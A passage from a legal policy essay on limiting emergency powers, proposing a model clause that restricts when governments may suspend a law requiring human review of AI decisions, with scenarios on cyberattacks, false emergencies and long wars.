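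Under present law, an emergency continues if Congress is too busy or divided to act. Several reformers want it to end unless Congress votes to continue it. The Brennan Center proposes that declarations end after 30 days unless Congress approves them, with another vote for each renewal. The libertarian Cato Institute also wants Congress to approve each annual renewal. Somin (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that presidents have tried to turn emergency powers into "blank checks".

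### Ackerman's rising majorities

Legislatures can also renew a power out of habit, as Congress has done with the Defense Production Act. The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a remedy in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about terrorist attacks. The president could act alone for a week or two, after which a simple majority of the legislature could continue the emergency for about two months. The next renewal would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%, so a minority of just over a fifth could eventually end the emergency.

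The House of Representatives first passed the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law of 2001, by 357 to 66, or 84%, so even Ackerman's highest threshold would not have stopped it. In December 2005 the House voted to renew the act's expiring powers by 251 to 174, or 59%. Under Ackerman's rule, those powers would have ended. These votes suggest that his scheme would do very little in the frightened first weeks of an emergency but could matter a great deal once legislators began to disagree.

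One objection is that a fifth of the legislature could end an emergency that was still real, or demand favours for keeping it going. Absences could also end one. Ukraine's parliament has 450 seats, and its renewals of martial law have typically received between 300 and 360 votes. If the rule had required 80% of all seats, which is 360, the country could have lost its emergency powers during an invasion that almost no member denied. A threshold based on votes cast would solve the problem of absences, but a minority could still block renewal.

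David Cole, another law professor, objected in *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that Ackerman relied too much on politicians, who are under pressure to renew, and too little on courts.

Governments can also avoid a demanding procedure by using another law. South Africa's constitution has a mild version of Ackerman's rule, requiring a majority for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60% for later ones. During Covid-19 the government instead used a disaster law, under which a minister extended the restrictions a month at a time for about two years. The government may have chosen that law because it suited an epidemic better, but using it also avoided those votes.

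### What courts can check

Courts are usually reluctant to decide whether an emergency exists. The Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies* notes that American judges often defer to the president on national security. Diamond, who works for an environmental law group, says judges often treat a challenge to a declaration as a political question. This matters because nearly 100 American emergency provisions set no meaningful condition beyond the declaration itself.

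Judges are more willing to ask whether a particular measure is lawful or necessary than whether an emergency exists. In 2004 Britain's highest court considered the detention without trial of foreign terrorism suspects. Eight of the nine judges ruled against the detention, though only one rejected the claim that there was an emergency. In February 2026 the American Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs because the emergency law did not authorise them. Some judges also question the government's factual claims. A judge Trump had appointed blocked his use of National Guard troops in Oregon, finding that his determination was "simply untethered to facts".

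An exemption is easier to review if a judge can test its conditions with evidence. A judge can test whether a power company can run the grid with an operator approving each switch, but not whether an exemption serves "the national interest." The clause should also have someone other than the official who wants the exemption decide whether it is justified. The main weakness of the Clean Air Act's exemption is that it leaves this decision to that official.

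A drafter should also keep officials from using broader emergency laws to bypass the exemption's limits. A post on the legal blog Notice & Comment proposes that courts presume a broad emergency law adds no new power where a more specific law already applies. An AI law with its own emergency clause would benefit from that presumption and could state it explicitly.

### A model clause

The clause below would belong to a law requiring human review of AI decisions. A legislature could reasonably choose different numbers.

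1. **Declaration.** The government may declare an emergency if a war, attack or disaster prevents essential services or war industries from operating while they obey this Act. It must publish its reasons the same day.
2. **Permits.** During the emergency, the regulator may release a named firm or public body from a stated duty for up to 90 days. The applicant must show that obeying the duty would stop it from supplying something essential. Only the legislature may release a class of firms.
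3. **Urgent action.** An operator may act without a permit if waiting would endanger life or an essential service. It must tell the regulator within 24 hours and stop if the regulator refuses a permit.
4. **Fixed duties.** Every operator must keep a means for a person to stop the system, record each decision that no person reviewed, and have people check a random 2% of those decisions. Anyone whom such a decision harms may have a person review it within six months.
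5. **Expiry.** The declaration lapses after 30 days unless the legislature renews it, for up to 90 days at a time. After a year, renewal needs 60% of votes cast. A new declaration on substantially the same facts counts as a renewal.
6. **Publication.** The regulator must publish each permit within a week. For security reasons it may wait up to a year, if it gives the permit to a legislative committee at once.
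7. **Review.** Anyone may ask a court whether the facts support a declaration or permit. The court may examine secret evidence.
8. **Restoration.** All permits and class releases end with the declaration. Operators then have 60 days to obey every duty again, and must keep enough trained staff throughout to do so.
9. **No other route.** No other law lets the government suspend this Act unless it expressly says so.

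The draft's second paragraph draws on Britain's permits of 1914. The eighth follows the restoration duty of 1919, which began on a fixed date, rather than the 1942 version, which depended on a minister to start it. The sixth goes further than the National Emergencies Act, which requires the president to publish the declaration but not a list of the firms that benefit. Some delay in publishing that list is sensible, because attackers could use it to find power companies that have stopped supervising their AI systems.

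### A long war

In a four-year war, the legislature would have to vote 16 times to keep the declaration in force, and the last 12 votes would need a 60% majority. In 1942, 13,000 firms used Britain's general order. If that many firms each needed a permit every 90 days, the regulator would decide about 52,000 applications a year. If each application took an official half a day, the work would require roughly 115 officials. A country at war could find that many, but perhaps not within the first month.

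The more likely failure is that the legislature would exempt whole industries. In a single afternoon in May 1940, Parliament gave the government control over all persons and property, and a legislature in that mood would approve almost anything. The clause would still require it to vote again three months later.

The 2% sample would give the legislature some evidence for that vote. An agency that decided 200,000 claims would check 4,000 of them. If 5% of decisions were wrong, and the reviewers recognised the errors, the sample would measure that rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. At 20 minutes a file, checking them would take one full-time employee less than a year.

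Keeping enough caseworkers to restore full review would be much more expensive. At the same pace, reviewing every claim would take about 40 people, and the armed forces would want them elsewhere. Ministers would probably try to drop the duty to keep trained staff before any other.

The clause also does not narrow the law's separate military exemption, which needs its own limit, such as the word "exclusively" in the EU's AI Act.

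### A cyberattack

Suppose hackers attack a power company at two in the morning, and its AI system can isolate damaged substations faster than an operator can approve each step. Under the third paragraph, the company could immediately stop requiring approval and notify the regulator within 24 hours. Staff could still stop the system. The clause should work well here because the company can act before anyone debates the legal position.

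The harder case comes weeks later, when the attack is over but the company says another could begin at any moment. The United States has had a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks since April 2015, and the president renewed it in March 2026. The clause would require regular votes and evidence that the approval requirement still prevented the company from operating. But legislators might accept the same warning every 90 days, and a court would have to judge technical claims that only the company and the security services fully understood. If defending the grid will always require decisions faster than people can approve them, the legislature should change the limit through ordinary law.

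### A false claim of emergency

Suppose a president declares that a backlog of benefit claims is a national emergency and tells agencies to stop human review. The first paragraph excludes this, because a backlog is not a war, attack or disaster. A claimant could sue, and the declaration would lapse after 30 days without a vote.

A pretext is more convincing when it is partly true. Diamond argues that Trump used the 2025 energy emergency as such a pretext. Trump claimed that the country produced too little energy, but his administration used the emergency to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews while obstructing wind farms that would have supplied more energy. A court applying the model clause could treat such conduct as evidence that the emergency was false.

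The clause is much weaker if the president's party controls the legislature. A simple majority could then keep a doubtful emergency going for a year, and only the courts could stop it.

### The case for wide discretion

The Brennan Center criticizes American practice but accepts the basic argument for emergency powers, which is that existing law may not be enough in an unforeseen crisis and may take too long to change. Alexander Hamilton made the argument more strongly in 1787, when he wrote that "the circumstances that endanger the safety of nations are infinite". Any list of permitted emergencies will omit some, possibly the most important one.

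Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule also argue that the executive has more information than judges or legislators and can act faster, so court review mostly adds delay. Some mistakes by a court would also do more harm than others. If it wrongly blocks an exemption during an invasion, the country might lose a battle, whereas if it wrongly allows one, some people will lose benefits that a later review could restore.

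A strict emergency clause may reduce protection. Officials who face a real danger may break it, which makes the next breach easier. A government that thinks the clause is too strict might also refuse to pass any limit on AI delegation, or insist on a much wider military exemption.

These arguments for discretion are strong in the first days of a crisis, and the model clause allows a good deal of it then. They are much less persuasive after six months, when the government has had time to explain itself and legislators to amend the law.

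### A government that breaks the clause

No wording can make a government obey. The International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, found that states take emergency measures with or without declaring an emergency or notifying anyone. A limit on AI delegation would be especially easy to break unnoticed, because nobody outside a benefits office can see that its staff have stopped reading the files, whereas neighbours could see a factory's lights on at midnight.

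A legislature's vote can keep an exemption narrow only if the executive accepts the result. Germany's 1919 constitution let the president govern by emergency decree but required him to withdraw a decree if parliament demanded it. When parliament did so in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it the same day and soon issued a new decree.

A government with a reliable majority can repeal the clause rather than break it, as New York repealed its human review requirement. A constitutional rule would be harder to repeal, but few countries are likely to write a requirement for human caseworkers into their constitutions.

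Firms and officials have more reason to care about the wording than a determined president does. A power company informally asked to drop human control can ask for the permit, and its lawyers will want one, because without it the company could be liable for whatever goes wrong. An official who refuses to switch off human review can cite a paragraph of the Act. That protection depends on courts still enforcing the law and on the government still needing officials to cooperate.
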